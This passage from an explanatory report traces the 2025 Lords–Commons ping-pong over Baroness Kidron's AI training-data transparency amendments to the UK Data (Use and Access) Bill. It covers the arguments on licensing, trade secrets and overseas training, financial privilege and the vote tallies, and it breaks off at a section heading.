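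Bryant replied that licensing was already happening under the existing law. Publishers and music labels had signed deals with AI companies, and he wanted more such deals. He had spoken to publishing houses, including Taylor & Francis, and found many determined to license their work. They wanted payment, and they wanted someone who asked a chatbot about immunotherapy to get the latest research rather than an answer five or six years out of date.

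His example shows where a market can develop without disclosure. An AI company needs the publisher's cooperation to get a steady supply of new specialist research, much of which is behind a paywall, but it can get a novel from a pirate website without the novelist's cooperation. One author in the Lords said on 2 June that AI companies had paid about £3,000 for one of the author's 20 books and nothing for the other 19. The author could not know whether the companies did not want those books or already had them, and so could not tell whether to offer them a licence or seek legal advice.

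Kidron added that disclosure would help British AI companies. A start-up that pays for its data has higher costs than a rival that takes the same data for free, and she warned that the government was letting big tech "sew up that market too". At a meeting she hosted in May, she said, creators, AI companies and technical experts described many technical ways of providing transparency, but all agreed that the incentives had to change first and that the technology would follow.

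Disclosure would have helped the start-up only if it led to lawsuits or licences, because revealing the rival's free copying would not make the rival pay. A large American company might list the works it had used, say that American law allowed the copying, and keep its advantage. The start-up would also have had to pay for its own disclosures, although 49B and 49D would have let ministers write lighter rules for small firms.

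### One rule or a whole package

Ministers' most frequent objection was that Kidron's approach was piecemeal. Bryant wanted to deal with all the issues "in the round", including enforcement, technical ways for owners to reserve their rights, developers' access to high-quality data, and people's rights over their own likeness. He also asked who, if anyone, should own the copyright in a work made by AI, and said nobody in either House had addressed this. In her opening speech on 19 May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Jones objected to "jumping straight from reporting on four things to regulating one thing". The four things were the subjects of the report the government had already promised.

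She argued that deciding on transparency first would "hamstring" the government when it decided the other issues. She also argued that Parliament might have to legislate twice, telling peers on 2 June that earlier governments had rushed laws through, found them inadequate and started again. She did not name any of these laws.

Bryant gave a more concrete reason on 3 June. The day before, a prominent figure in the music business had explained to him in detail what transparency would require for music, and had said that publishing would need something completely different. This is plausible because a song can involve separate copyrights in the composition and the recording, often with different owners, while a photograph on a website may have no title or credit, so a single rule might not suit either.

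Kidron answered that disclosure was "a separate and different problem" from the others. Lord Berkeley, a composer, said that he and others had warned the government before Brexit that musicians would have trouble touring in Europe. Boris Johnson's government said it would not let that happen, but the problem was still unresolved years later. Berkeley concluded that small issues become massive if nobody gets them right early. Baroness Harding argued for delivering parts of the solution as they became ready, and Viscount Camrose agreed with her that insisting on a perfect solution would get in the way of a good one.

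The piecemeal argument depends partly on whether owners would need disclosure under each of the four options in the government's consultation. If the law stayed the same, they would need it to find out who had copied their work. If Parliament required a licence for all training, they would need it to find out who had trained without one. Under the opt-out exception, they would need it to check that developers had respected their reservations. Only a broad exception with no opt-out would leave most owners with no legal use for the information, and ministers did not favour that option.

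So copyright owners would need some kind of disclosure whichever of the likelier options the government chose, though the details depended on the choice. An opt-out scheme, for example, would need a record of when a crawler copied a page and whether the owner had opted out by then. The January package fixed some details, such as monthly updates, before the consultation had closed, so the objection to piecemeal legislation had some force against it. The objection was much weaker against 49D, which left most of the detail to ministers and let them finish their report first.

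The order may also have mattered to ministers because, if Parliament had granted transparency first, the government would have had less to offer copyright owners in return for accepting an exception.

Bryant said on 3 June that a transparency requirement without enforcement would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because companies could simply refuse to comply. He was correct, but the point was awkward for him because the January package had included enforcement and the government had taken it out of the bill. Kidron had complained on 2 June that "they do not like the comprehensive one, but this one is not comprehensive enough".

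Kyle, by contrast, worried that 49D gave him too much freedom. He told MPs in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) that it would give the Secretary of State powers without specifying how to use them. His successors might use them in "vastly different ways", which would create instability when both industries wanted stability. He preferred an Act that both Houses had debated in full.

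Polly Billington, a Labour MP, told Bryant there was a precedent for giving ministers a power before they needed it. Before 2010, the last Labour government had included a clause in its Digital Economy Bill that let ministers act if illegal downloading threatened to seriously weaken the music industry. People called it the Napster clause, after the music-sharing service. Bryant replied that MPs can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and that a transparency rule would probably need a new offence. This was a real drawback of 49D, and Kidron had accepted it to give ministers flexibility.

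### The price of delay

Kidron told the House on 4 June that "inaction is not neutral" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). As long as there was no rule, companies could keep copying works without telling anyone. In May she had said that even ministers admitted the wider process might produce nothing until the end of the decade.

Bryant pointed out that Kidron's amendment "would do nothing today, or indeed for a considerable number of months". This was true of every version, but the government's own plan still had no date for legislation. When an MP asked him for a timetable on 3 June, Bryant said, in effect, that it would be as soon as possible, and explained that he did not control the legislative programme. He also argued that the draft bill required by 49F would delay legislation, because a real bill would still have to follow it. He was probably right, but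 49F did not stop ministers from introducing a real bill sooner.

Kyle's argument that it was partly too late was more troubling for Kidron's side. He said developers had already scraped much of the creative content on the internet, mostly in other countries, and "we cannot turn back time". Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, said OpenAI and Google were similarly arguing in their consultation responses that it was too late to act on what they had already taken, and that they needed more.

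Kidron had answered this on 19 May, arguing that developers constantly retrain their models and feed them up-to-date information, so the copying was not a single past event, and that some of the people it would affect had not yet started their careers. Her answer is most convincing for journalism, because chatbots need recent news and news loses much of its value within days. It is weaker for a novel from 1995, because a developer that already has a copy can reuse it in each new model. Even then, the author could use the disclosed information to ask for payment for the next model.

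She weakened her case by exaggerating when she said that the creative industries would be gone or "in tatters" by the time the government acted. Lord Vaizey, a Conservative former minister who said he was on her side, told peers on 2 June that the creative industries would not collapse without the amendment, and that it would not bring British AI to a halt.

### Trade secrets

Developers objected that detailed disclosure would expose their trade secrets. How well a model performs depends partly on which sources it is trained on and how much of each is used. A rival that saw the full list could copy those choices without running the experiments that led to them.

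Kidron raised the objection herself in a January speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2025). She said lobbyists were already telling the government that transparency "must not be too detailed". She thought this was hypocritical, because the companies were protecting their own intellectual property in products they could not have made without other people's. Even if it was, the objection still needs an answer, because a company may have been wrong to copy a book and still have a legitimate secret in how it filters and combines its data.

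Berkeley said in the debate on Westminster Brief on 11 June that training data was now "the key point of competitive advantage for AI firms", far more than their algorithms. He was explaining why companies would rather buy licences than publish under 49U, but he unintentionally helped the developers' case. If the data is that valuable, having to publish a list of it is a serious disadvantage. This would have affected companies that copied unlawfully, and also any that had no licence because an exception or a foreign law allowed the copying.

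49D was easier to reconcile with trade secrets than 49U because it gave information only to copyright owners, while 49U made it public. Competitors learn almost nothing when a company tells one novelist whether it used her novel, but they learn a great deal if it publishes its whole list. Even under 49D, a large publisher could have asked about a hundred thousand titles and pieced together much of a company's book collection, so the regulations would have needed some rules on confidentiality.

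Jones told peers on 19 May that no other territory had "cracked" the problem and that the European Union was "still struggling to find a workable solution". But the EU had already passed its AI Act in 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies must name their main datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily, but they do not have to list individual works.

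The template shows that a government can write a disclosure rule with trade secrets in mind, but it leaves out the detail that authors needed most and that Ayesha Bhatti had objected to in 49B. A novelist might learn from the summary that a company had used a big collection of books and still not know whether hers was in it.

### Training abroad

Jones and Kyle warned that Britain could not act alone. "We cannot ring-fence the UK away from the rest of the world," Jones said. Kyle told MPs not to imagine an "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have". He wanted to attract developers to Britain, where they would have to obey British law, and said the country had to win an "investment battle".

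A disclosure duty would have given companies little reason to train elsewhere. The leading developers were already training abroad, according to the government's consultation paper. Because the duty depended on where a company's users were, a developer that moved its training from London to Texas would still have had to disclose the same information. Existing copyright law gives a much stronger reason to move, because it requires a licence for commercial copying in Britain but not for copying in Texas. Kidron wanted to keep that law, and the government had proposed relaxing it.

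A company could still have escaped the duty by leaving the British market, but Kidron's supporters had heard such threats before. One MP said on 22 May that every time Parliament debated a law on technology companies, someone warned that they would stop investing, but "that has never been the case". Kidron said she had heard the same warning about data protection, online safety and competition law. She argued that strong copyright attracts business, citing the French broadcaster Canal+, which had named British copyright law among its first reasons for listing its shares in London. Canal+ is a media company, though, so its choice is weak evidence of what an AI developer would do.

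Kyle's remark about extraterritorial reach conflated applying British copyright law to copying in Texas with requiring companies that serve British customers to disclose information. The first is hard, and only the January package had tried it. Amendment 49D, which he was opposing that day, would have done only the second, which is much easier.

But he had identified a weakness in Kidron's main argument. For most of the models that British people use, knowing that a work was copied is not enough to enforce copyright, because the copying happened in a country where British copyright does not apply. Getty Images ran into this problem soon afterwards in its case against Stability AI. Getty already knew that Stability had used its pictures, but in late June 2025, during the trial, it dropped its claim that training on them infringed its copyright, because it had no evidence that the training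 took place in the UK.

Copyright owners could also have used the information to negotiate a licence or sue in the United States, for example. Bryant recalled on 14 May that Charles Dickens had fought to protect his copyright there because he felt he had less protection than at home. A British novelist in 2025 was in a similar position, although American law was changing. Russell told peers that the US Copyright Office had just challenged many of the large AI companies' arguments in a report.

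Brennan thought Britain should set an example. He said that countries with high copyright standards had historically persuaded others to adopt them, and that Britain had often led. This might have worked in the long run, but in Dickens's case it took many years, and the change came only after his death.

### Property and balance

Some of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had agreed on the facts. Kyle said on 22 May that the country had to strike a balance between the creative industries and AI, and that the Commons was not putting one sector's interests above the other's. Kidron found the idea of balance offensive, and said that no other industry had to hand over its property to a direct competitor "in the name of balance".

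English law treats copyright infringement as a separate wrong from theft. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because nobody weighs a thief's interests against an owner's, whereas copyright has always involved some balancing. Parliament has created exceptions for teaching and research because it thought the public benefit justified the harm to owners. It was reasonable for ministers to ask whether AI deserved another exception, but less reasonable to refuse to help owners enforce the existing law while they decided.

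Kyle said that copyright law was "very certain" but "not fit for purpose", because creators had suffered all their losses so far under it. Kidron thought the same losses were a reason to enforce the law rather than change it. The consultation had justified reform partly by saying the law was disputed. Clement-Jones thought Kyle's new position was worse, because it implied that the government understood owners' rights and wanted to change them anyway.

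Neither side had good figures. In January Kidron quoted an International Monetary Fund estimate, which the prime minister had used, that AI could bring Britain gains averaging up to £47 billion a year over a decade. She asked why anyone would give up creative industries worth £126 billion for that. But £126 billion was roughly those industries' annual contribution to the economy, and nobody had shown that unlicensed training would destroy all of it. The £47 billion also did not depend on an opt-out exception, because a British hospital or bank can benefit from a model wherever it was trained.

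The government's own analysis was not much better. Kidron said she had asked officials for an impact assessment and that it consisted of eight bullet points. Bryant accepted in May that quoting the size of each sector was quite different from working out the economic effect of each option, and said the government would work out those effects.

Some peers cared less about the sums than about who would lose the money. Lord Cashman, a Labour peer and former actor, remembered a friend, the character actress Claire Davenport, whose work had dried up after early success. When a cheque occasionally came for something she had made 10 or 20 years before, she would say, "Now I can eat". Lord Forsyth argued from Conservative principles that a free society depends on private property, and added that he had believed in a fair day's pay since he was a student socialist.

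Those who sided with the government did not necessarily oppose disclosure. Lord Liddle, a Labour peer, said on 2 June that Kidron had won the argument and that no government could now ignore her concerns, but he could not see "how passing this amendment is going to solve the problem". Lord Knight of Weymouth, also Labour, had not voted with the government on the issue before 4 June. That day he still called the companies' conduct "daylight robbery", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), but he had decided to support ministers. His first reason was that the two Houses were "perilously close to losing an important Bill".

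## How did the two Houses reach agreement?

As Lord Knight said, Parliament could lose the bill, because a bill can receive royal assent only once both Houses have agreed on every word. Until then, they pass it back and forth in a stage called ping-pong. Between 12 May and 11 June 2025, the Lords debated the data bill five times during this stage and the Commons four times. Peers finally accepted the government's promises to report on AI and copyright, with no duty on anyone to disclose training data.

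Much of this result came from procedure. The rules of ping-pong help to explain why Baroness Kidron kept replacing her amendments with weaker ones, and how the Commons broke a deadlock in June by offering peers something they had already passed over.

| Date in 2025 | House | What it did on AI and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Added the January package to the bill |
| 7 May | Commons | Passed the bill without the package, but with reporting clauses (Amendments 45 and 46) |
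| 12 May | Lords | Proposed 49B |
| 14 May | Commons | Rejected 49B as a charge on public funds |
| 19 May | Lords | Gave up 49B and proposed 49D |
| 22 May | Commons | Rejected 49D as a charge on public funds |
| 2 June | Lords | Gave up 49D and proposed 49F |
| 3 June | Commons | Rejected 49F on its merits |
| 4 June | Lords | Insisted on 49F |
| 10 June | Commons | Insisted on rejecting 49F and offered 49P to 49T |
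| 11 June | Lords | Accepted 49P to 49T after Lord Berkeley withdrew 49U |

### A charge on public funds

Peers voted the January package into the bill at report stage, against the government's advice. The government then used its Commons majority to take the package out. Commons Amendment 49 removed one part of it, clause 137. All the replacements the two Houses later proposed for that clause, and the reasons they gave each other, have numbers starting with 49. For example, Amendment 49B is a Lords proposal, and 49C is the Commons' reason for rejecting it.

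The bill had its report stage and third reading in the Commons on 7 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). That day, the government added two clauses of its own, Commons Amendments 45 and 46. They required ministers to publish, within 12 months of royal assent, an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to cover transparency, technical measures, developers' access to data, and licensing.

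Several groups could take some credit for these clauses. Dame Caroline Dinenage said that the Commons culture and science committees had written jointly about the impact assessment in February. Chris Bryant told her on 3 June that some of the government's commitments had "sprung directly from what her Select Committee asked us to do", as Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025) records. A week later he told the Conservatives that the government's additions almost exactly matched amendments they had tabled in the Commons. The Lords probably deserve some credit too, because without their January vote the bill would have had no AI clauses for the government to replace.

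When the bill came back to the Lords on 12 May, peers formally agreed to the removal of clause 137 and proposed amendment 49B instead. Two days later, the Deputy Speaker, Nusrat Ghani, told MPs that 49B engaged financial privilege, the Commons' claim to sole control of public money, which dates from the seventeenth century. MPs could still accept the amendment, and she said that if they did, she would have the usual waiver entered in the Journal, the official record of the House's decisions (Hansard, *Consideration of Lords message*, 2025). The Commons regularly waives its privilege when the government accepts a Lords amendment that costs money.

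The government objected to 49B, and MPs rejected it. Their reason, numbered 49C in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* of 14 May, was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds". The Commons offered no further reason, "trusting that this Reason may be deemed sufficient". By custom, MPs give no other reason when they reject an amendment that engages financial privilege, even if they have debated its merits at length.

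MPs had not spent long on the merits either. Under the timetable in TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords] (Programme) (No. 2)* (2025), they had two hours for everything the Lords had sent back, including separate disputes about how digital identity services should record a person's sex and about the definition of scientific research.

By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on grounds of cost. They may propose an alternative, but it should not invite rejection on the same grounds. Kidron therefore needed a cheaper amendment, and she proposed 49D on 19 May. In Hansard's *Arrangement of Business* (2025), the government's Chief Whip in the Lords reminded peers that they had already spent over 38 hours on the bill, including four and a half on the last round of ping-pong, and that they did not need to make long speeches about issues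 everyone knew.

Peers voted for 49D, which made enforcement optional, but on 22 May another Deputy Speaker, Caroline Nokes, told MPs that it too engaged financial privilege, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). This is probably because a power to enforce rules is also a power to spend public money on enforcing them, even if ministers never use it. Baroness Jones later said that enforcement had caused the problem. MPs rejected 49D, and their reason, 49E, which Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) reproduces, was identical to 49C.

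Kidron complained that the bar for invoking financial privilege was very low. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a Conservative former minister, accused the government of wasting two rounds by "hiding behind points of process". His accusation was only partly fair, because Bryant and Peter Kyle had both argued against the amendments on their merits in the Commons. The Speaker, not the government, also decides whether an amendment engages privilege, though ministers could have asked MPs to waive it. By relying on privilege instead, they avoided stating their real objections in the formal message to the Lords and left Kidron guessing what sort of amendment they might accept. She asked for less each time she replaced an amendment to avoid the objection about cost.

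The debate of 22 May brought some movement. Kyle noted that the Houses had settled their disputes over sex data and scientific research, which left AI and copyright as the only obstacle. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided". He also announced working groups of experts from both industries on transparency, licensing and technical standards. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked whether Kyle would praise the Lords, since he might not have felt the need to offer any of this without their determination. Kyle acknowledged the point (Lewis, 2025, *DSIT*).

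### The Lords insist

On 29 May the government tabled its motion for the next round. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the motion asked peers to give up 49D and offered nothing in return. But when the debate opened on 2 June, Jones made three promises. The government would publish the impact assessment and the report within nine months instead of 12. The report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any rules. If ministers had not published both documents within six months, they would update Parliament on their progress.

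In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Kidron said this was the first she had heard of the promises, "probably because she knows that they are not profound or significant". She welcomed them but carried on with 49F, and peers voted for it. 49F required only a ministerial statement and a draft bill, so it did not require anyone to pay for a regulator and did not engage financial privilege.

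The Commons rejected it the next day after about 40 minutes of debate. This time MPs had to explain their decision, and Reason 49G, in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* of 11 June, did not mention money. They considered the statement unnecessary because the government was already going to publish an assessment and a report, and they thought it "not appropriate" to require draft legislation within three months of those documents.

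Bryant added a constitutional objection. He said that no Parliament can bind its successor, and that he knew of no bill that had required a future bill and specified its contents. He also asked who would judge whether the enforcement provisions in the draft were good enough.

Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 was a recent precedent. It gave the government six months to publish a draft bill on environmental protection and listed what the bill had to contain, including a public authority that could take enforcement action against ministers. That section also grew out of a government defeat in the Lords. Ministers published the draft in December 2018 without any constitutional difficulty. Parliament had not bound its successors, because a later Parliament could have repealed the duty or rejected the bill. Bryant had a better point in asking who would judge the draft, but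 the same question applied in 2018 and did not stop Parliament.

The Commons had rejected 49F on its merits, so the convention about public money no longer applied and peers were free to insist on the amendment. On 4 June Jones, for the government, offered to write her three promises into the bill as amendments 49H to 49M if the Lords would give up 49F. Kidron moved to replace this offer with the words "do insist on its Amendment 49F", and peers voted for her motion. Their formal reason, 49N, was only that they wanted the Commons to consider the matter again.

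As Kidron pointed out, this was the first time the Lords had insisted on any of their amendments to the bill. They had defeated the government on AI and copyright four times before, but each time with a new proposal. Because peers had replaced the minister's motion with Kidron's, they never voted directly on 49H to 49M.

### How close the bill came to falling

By convention, a bill fails if the Lords insist on an amendment and the Commons then insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative, because neither House has anything left to consider. This is called double insistence. The Lords took the first of these two steps on 4 June, when they voted to insist on their amendment.

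Before the vote, Jones had warned peers that they were choosing whether they wanted "the entire Bill to fall". She listed what the country would lose, including help for coroners investigating children's deaths, new offences on deepfake intimate images, and changes that would save 140,000 hours of NHS time a year. Kidron resented this because she had campaigned for the coroner measures herself.

Kidron answered that the Commons could accept 49F, propose an alternative, or insist on rejecting it and lose the bill. Before deciding to go ahead, she had checked with the Public Bill Office that she could not bring down the bill by herself. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness O'Loan, a crossbencher, both asked Jones to confirm that a vote for Kidron would not be fatal to the bill. According to Hansard, Jones would say only that there was "a danger that the Bill will collapse"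 if the Lords carried on. Kidron was right about the procedure, and Jones's warning made sense only if the government was prepared to lose its own bill.

The two sides also argued about whether it mattered that the bill had started in the Lords. Jones said Kidron had written to peers that this made the bill unusual, and that if they insisted on the amendment, the government would have to accept it or let the bill fall. Bryant told MPs on 10 June that it was "simply not true" that different rules applied.

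Bryant was right about double insistence, which kills a bill wherever it began. But the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons override the Lords afterwards only if the bill began in the Commons. MPs can pass such a bill again in the next session of Parliament. If the Lords reject it a second time, it can become law without their consent, provided that at least a year has passed since MPs first gave it a second reading. The data bill began in the Lords, so if it had fallen, ministers would have needed to introduce a new one in the Commons. If peers had blocked that too, ministers would have had to wait until the following session to override them.

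So peers had somewhat more leverage than they would have had over a Commons bill. In her letter, as Jones reported it, Kidron still overstated the position because she left out the possibility of an alternative amendment. Kidron did mention that possibility in the debate.

Ministers also had a deadline. Personal data can flow freely from the European Union to Britain because the European Commission has formally decided that British law protects it adequately. The decisions were due to expire on 27 June 2025, and the Commission had proposed extending them to December to leave time for the bill. On 4 June Lord Knight gave this as one reason not to risk losing the bill. Lord Clement-Jones replied that, if anything, the bill's contents made renewal more difficult. He may have been right, but the Commission needed to know what the law would be before it could assess it. Bryant told MPs on 10 June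 that a successful renewal depended on Britain settling the law as soon as possible.

The bill was in less danger than it appeared, because the government wanted it and had alternative amendments ready, and the Lords could not stop the government from using them. *AI and copyright data bill risks become victim of parliamentary battle*, from the law firm Wiggin, reflected fears at the time that the dispute could defeat the bill.

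### Were the Lords entitled to insist?

Jones and Bryant argued that the elected House should prevail. Bryant said this mattered even more because Labour had barely a fifth of the members of the Lords, so a government with a large Commons majority could repeatedly lose votes in the upper House. Some of Kidron's supporters found the argument persuasive. Lord Brennan, who had been an MP for 23 years, agreed with Kidron about AI companies but could not vote to send back an amendment that MPs had clearly rejected, especially one he thought inadequate.

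Kidron did not dispute that the Commons should have the last word, and said she had once described herself as "a turkey that will vote for Christmas". But she argued that the Lords had not yet had a proper answer. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer who had been an MP for 27 years, said MPs had never had a choice between two proposals because the government had not offered an alternative in any round of ping-pong. He thought ministers would have to offer one if peers insisted.

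Rooker's argument is convincing but incomplete. The primacy of the Commons settles which House prevails in the end, but there is no fixed limit on how many times the Lords may ask the Commons to reconsider first. Both sides looked for one in past practice. Citing House of Lords Library research, Lord Russell said that 14 bills that started in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong since 1997, and that two of them had reached five, so peers were not in "virgin or new territory". By the same figures, however, only three bills in 28 years had gone beyond three rounds.

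Bryant mentioned two other long disputes, over the Prevention of Terrorism Bill of 2005 and the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Bill of 2007. In those cases, he said, peers objected to something the government had put in, whereas with the data bill they wanted to add a subject it had left out. The distinction is reasonable and helps to explain why ministers felt ambushed. But the corporate manslaughter bill is an awkward example for a minister who wanted the Lords to stop, because peers kept insisting that it should cover deaths in custody and the government eventually gave way.

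Ministers also appealed to election promises. Under the Salisbury convention, the Lords do not reject a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto, or wreck it with amendments. Bryant told MPs on 3 June that both major parties had committed themselves to bringing back the data bill, and that the Lords were "barring the Commons from fulfilling a pledge". Lord Knight also called it a manifesto commitment. Clement-Jones denied this and said there was "no Salisbury convention that can be invoked".

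Clement-Jones was closer to the truth. Labour's manifesto promised some of the bill's measures, such as giving coroners more access to data after a child's death, but it did not promise the bill itself. Jones was more careful than Bryant and said only that the bill delivered many manifesto commitments. Even if the convention had applied, it would not have helped ministers much, because the Lords often amend manifesto bills. None of Kidron's amendments would have removed or weakened the measures Labour had promised.

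Kidron could also quote a Labour election promise. In its separate manifesto for the creative industries, the party had promised to "support, maintain and promote the UK's strong copyright regime". Ministers could answer that the bill left the copyright regime as it was, but the promise made it harder for them to present the Lords as the ones defying the voters.

Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, asked Jones which Cabinet minister or adviser would take responsibility if the Commons chose to collapse the bill. She repeated that the primacy of the Commons was vital. If the bill had fallen, the government would have made the final decision, and it could have avoided that outcome without accepting anything it disliked. Peers would have deserved some of the blame, since they knew that insisting made the collapse possible. But Kidron had said publicly that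 she would accept any alternative from the Commons, even a poor one, so the government would have had trouble blaming her if it had then let the bill die.

### The same amendments again

On 10 June, Bryant moved that the Commons insist on rejecting 49F. On its own, this would have completed the double insistence and caused the bill to fall, but the motion also proposed five amendments in lieu, which prevented that.

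These amendments, 49P to 49T, were the ones Jones had offered on 4 June, with new numbers and changes only to how some of them identified the lines they were changing. 49P and 49Q (previously 49H and 49J) shortened the deadlines for the impact assessment and the report from 12 months to nine. 49R (previously 49K) added enforcement to the subjects of the report, 49S (previously 49L) extended the report to AI systems developed outside the UK, and 49T (previously 49M) required the progress statement. Jones confirmed to peers the next day that the amendments were the same.

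Kidron called it a "pretence that these are in any meaningful sense amendments in lieu". She said peers had already "resoundingly rejected" the amendments, which was not quite accurate, since peers had never voted on them separately. In any case, the convention requires only that the Commons offer an alternative, which need not be new or even move towards what the Lords want.

The Lords' vote to insist won no concessions beyond those Jones had already offered, though peers had hoped for more. Lord Stevenson wanted the government to take a power to make transparency regulations, with no timetable. Kidron had asked for something closer to Amendment 49D. Ministers could have offered either, and several of their own MPs had urged them to take a reserve power.

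Kidron's promise to accept the outcome and not press her case again may help explain why the two Houses reached agreement. She probably needed to make it, because some of her supporters feared losing the bill and others disliked defying the elected House. But it also meant ministers could expect her to accept any alternative they offered. Bryant read her words to MPs on 10 June, thanked her for them and said it was time for the bill to go forward.

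"The Lords have been persistent," he told MPs. According to Hansard, he presented the reporting clauses, the shorter deadlines and the progress statement as the government's responses to the peers' concerns. The June changes, at least, can be traced directly to ping-pong. Jones announced them in the Lords on 2 June and said that the two extra subjects for the report came from points Kidron's original amendment had raised.

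Dinenage thought the extra subjects should have been in the report from the start, and that ministers were giving themselves nine months to work out "what we already know", that the opt-out exception was unworkable. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson summed up the concession as "Just three months", the time cut from the deadline.

The government offered one new thing outside the bill, a cross-party group of MPs and peers to serve as an informal sounding board while it developed its policy. Dame Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee of select committee chairs, complained that the department had emailed the idea to two committees late on a Friday night from an unmonitored inbox. Bryant apologised. Dinenage, whose committee had received one of the emails, called the group "a distraction technique" in the debate recorded in Hansard (2025), though she said her committee would take part. She had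 seen the previous government's talks between AI companies and the creative industries fail, and she expected the same result.

### Lord Berkeley withdraws

The bill returned to the Lords on 11 June, during the dinner break. By the Chief Whip's updated count, peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the last four rounds of ping-pong. Lord Forsyth said that in about 25 years as a member he could not recall the House holding ping-pong over dinner.

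Berkeley asked the Lords to reject the Commons' five amendments and propose 49U instead. This would not have endangered the bill, because the Lords would have been making a new proposal rather than insisting on 49F. He said he did not want a vote but would have no choice if the government gave no meaningful response.

Jones replied, according to Hansard, that if peers voted for 49U, the government would "of course, have to offer an amendment in lieu", but that the substance of its position would be the same the next time. A week earlier she had warned that the bill might collapse, but she now indicated that another government defeat would not end it and would gain peers nothing.

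She also assured Berkeley that the government's plans would protect copyright owners as much as possible through transparency, enforcement and payment, and that its report would include proposals for doing so. She invited him to join the parliamentary working group. None of this bound ministers to legislate, and it was much less than he had asked for.

Forsyth and Baroness Harding, both Conservatives, said they would vote with Berkeley, and Clement-Jones promised that the Liberal Democrats would back him "to the hilt". But Kidron would not vote, because of her promise. The Conservative front bench had said since 2 June that it would not take part in protracted ping-pong, and Forsyth said his party had whipped its members on that principle. Berkeley might well have lost a vote, although he did not give this as his reason for stopping.

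He told the House that many peers on the government benches felt torn, and that he did not want to put them through another vote. He wanted to show the Commons that the Lords could "act with dignity". He said, "I have decided on this occasion that enough probably is enough," and withdrew his motion. Peers then accepted amendments 49P to 49T without a vote.

The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *UK data use and access bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) that the Commons had rejected the transparency amendments but that the government had nine months to produce its economic impact assessment. That period began on 19 June, when the bill received royal assent.

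## Who supported the amendments in Parliament and outside it?

Peers voted on AI and copyright five times before Lord Berkeley withdrew his motion, and the government lost every time, by between 19 and 171 votes. More than 50 Liberal Democrats voted with Baroness Kidron each time. The size of her majority depended mostly on how many Conservatives and crossbenchers turned up. In the Commons, the opposition parties were voting in support of her amendments by mid-May, but Labour had 403 of the 650 MPs and did not need other parties' votes. Outside Parliament, the newspapers, the music and publishing industries and some famous singers supported her. AI developers mostly made their case through consultation responses and trade associations.

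### Why the government kept losing in the Lords

A general election can give a party control of the Commons, but it does not change who sits in the Lords. Most peers hold their seats for life, and in 2025 some still sat there because they had inherited a title. The Conservatives, who had just spent 14 years in office, remained the largest group. No party has a majority, and crossbenchers have no whips (party managers who tell members how to vote). A Labour government can therefore win a contested vote only if enough of its opponents stay away or disagree with each other.

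The last five columns of this table show who voted for the amendments. "Others" are bishops, members of smaller parties and unaffiliated peers.

| Date in 2025 | Amendment | Result | Majority | Conservative | Crossbench | Liberal Democrat | Labour | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 44A (January package) | 145–126 | 19 | 22 | 49 | 54 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 May | 49B | 272–125 | 147 | 156 | 39 | 53 | 7 | 17 |
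| 19 May | 49D | 289–118 | 171 | 123 | 67 | 58 | 18 | 23 |
| 2 June | 49F | 242–116 | 126 | 95 | 57 | 57 | 7 | 26 |
| 4 June | 49F (insisting) | 221–116 | 105 | 83 | 51 | 60 | 5 | 22 |

Labour peers cast nearly all the votes on the other side, between 110 and 122 each time.

Kidron won in January because 22 Conservatives voted for her, going further than their front bench. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no Conservative voting against her. Viscount Camrose, who was handling the bill for the party, and Lord True, its leader in the Lords, are not recorded as voting either way. Without the 22, she would have lost by 123 to 126. They included Lord Black of Brentwood, the deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, who voted for her all five times. Another was Lord Holmes, who in *Amendment 44A* said that not supporting her would be "beyond the edge of reason",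 a reference to the Bridget Jones film she had directed.

By 12 May the Conservative front bench had come to support Kidron, and Camrose, True and 154 other Conservatives voted for 49B, according to UK Parliament. Their votes account for all of the increase in her majority since January, as ten fewer crossbenchers and one fewer Liberal Democrat voted for her. Without the Conservatives, she would have lost by nine votes.

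A week later, Baroness Kidron would have won the vote on 49D by 48 even if no Conservative had voted. Conservative votes for the amendment fell to 123, but crossbench votes rose from 39 to 67. According to UK Parliament's records, the crossbenchers who had not voted in either earlier division included two former cabinet secretaries, Lord Butler of Brockwell and Lord Wilson of Dinton, and two retired senior judges, Lord Neuberger of Abbotsbury and Lord Burnett of Maldon. MPs had just rejected 49B, giving its cost as their only reason, and 49D was less demanding. Either fact might have persuaded peers who cared more about law and procedure than about music.

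Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who works on machine learning, was the only crossbencher to vote against 49D. He had supported the January package but opposed every later version.

### Why the majorities fell in June

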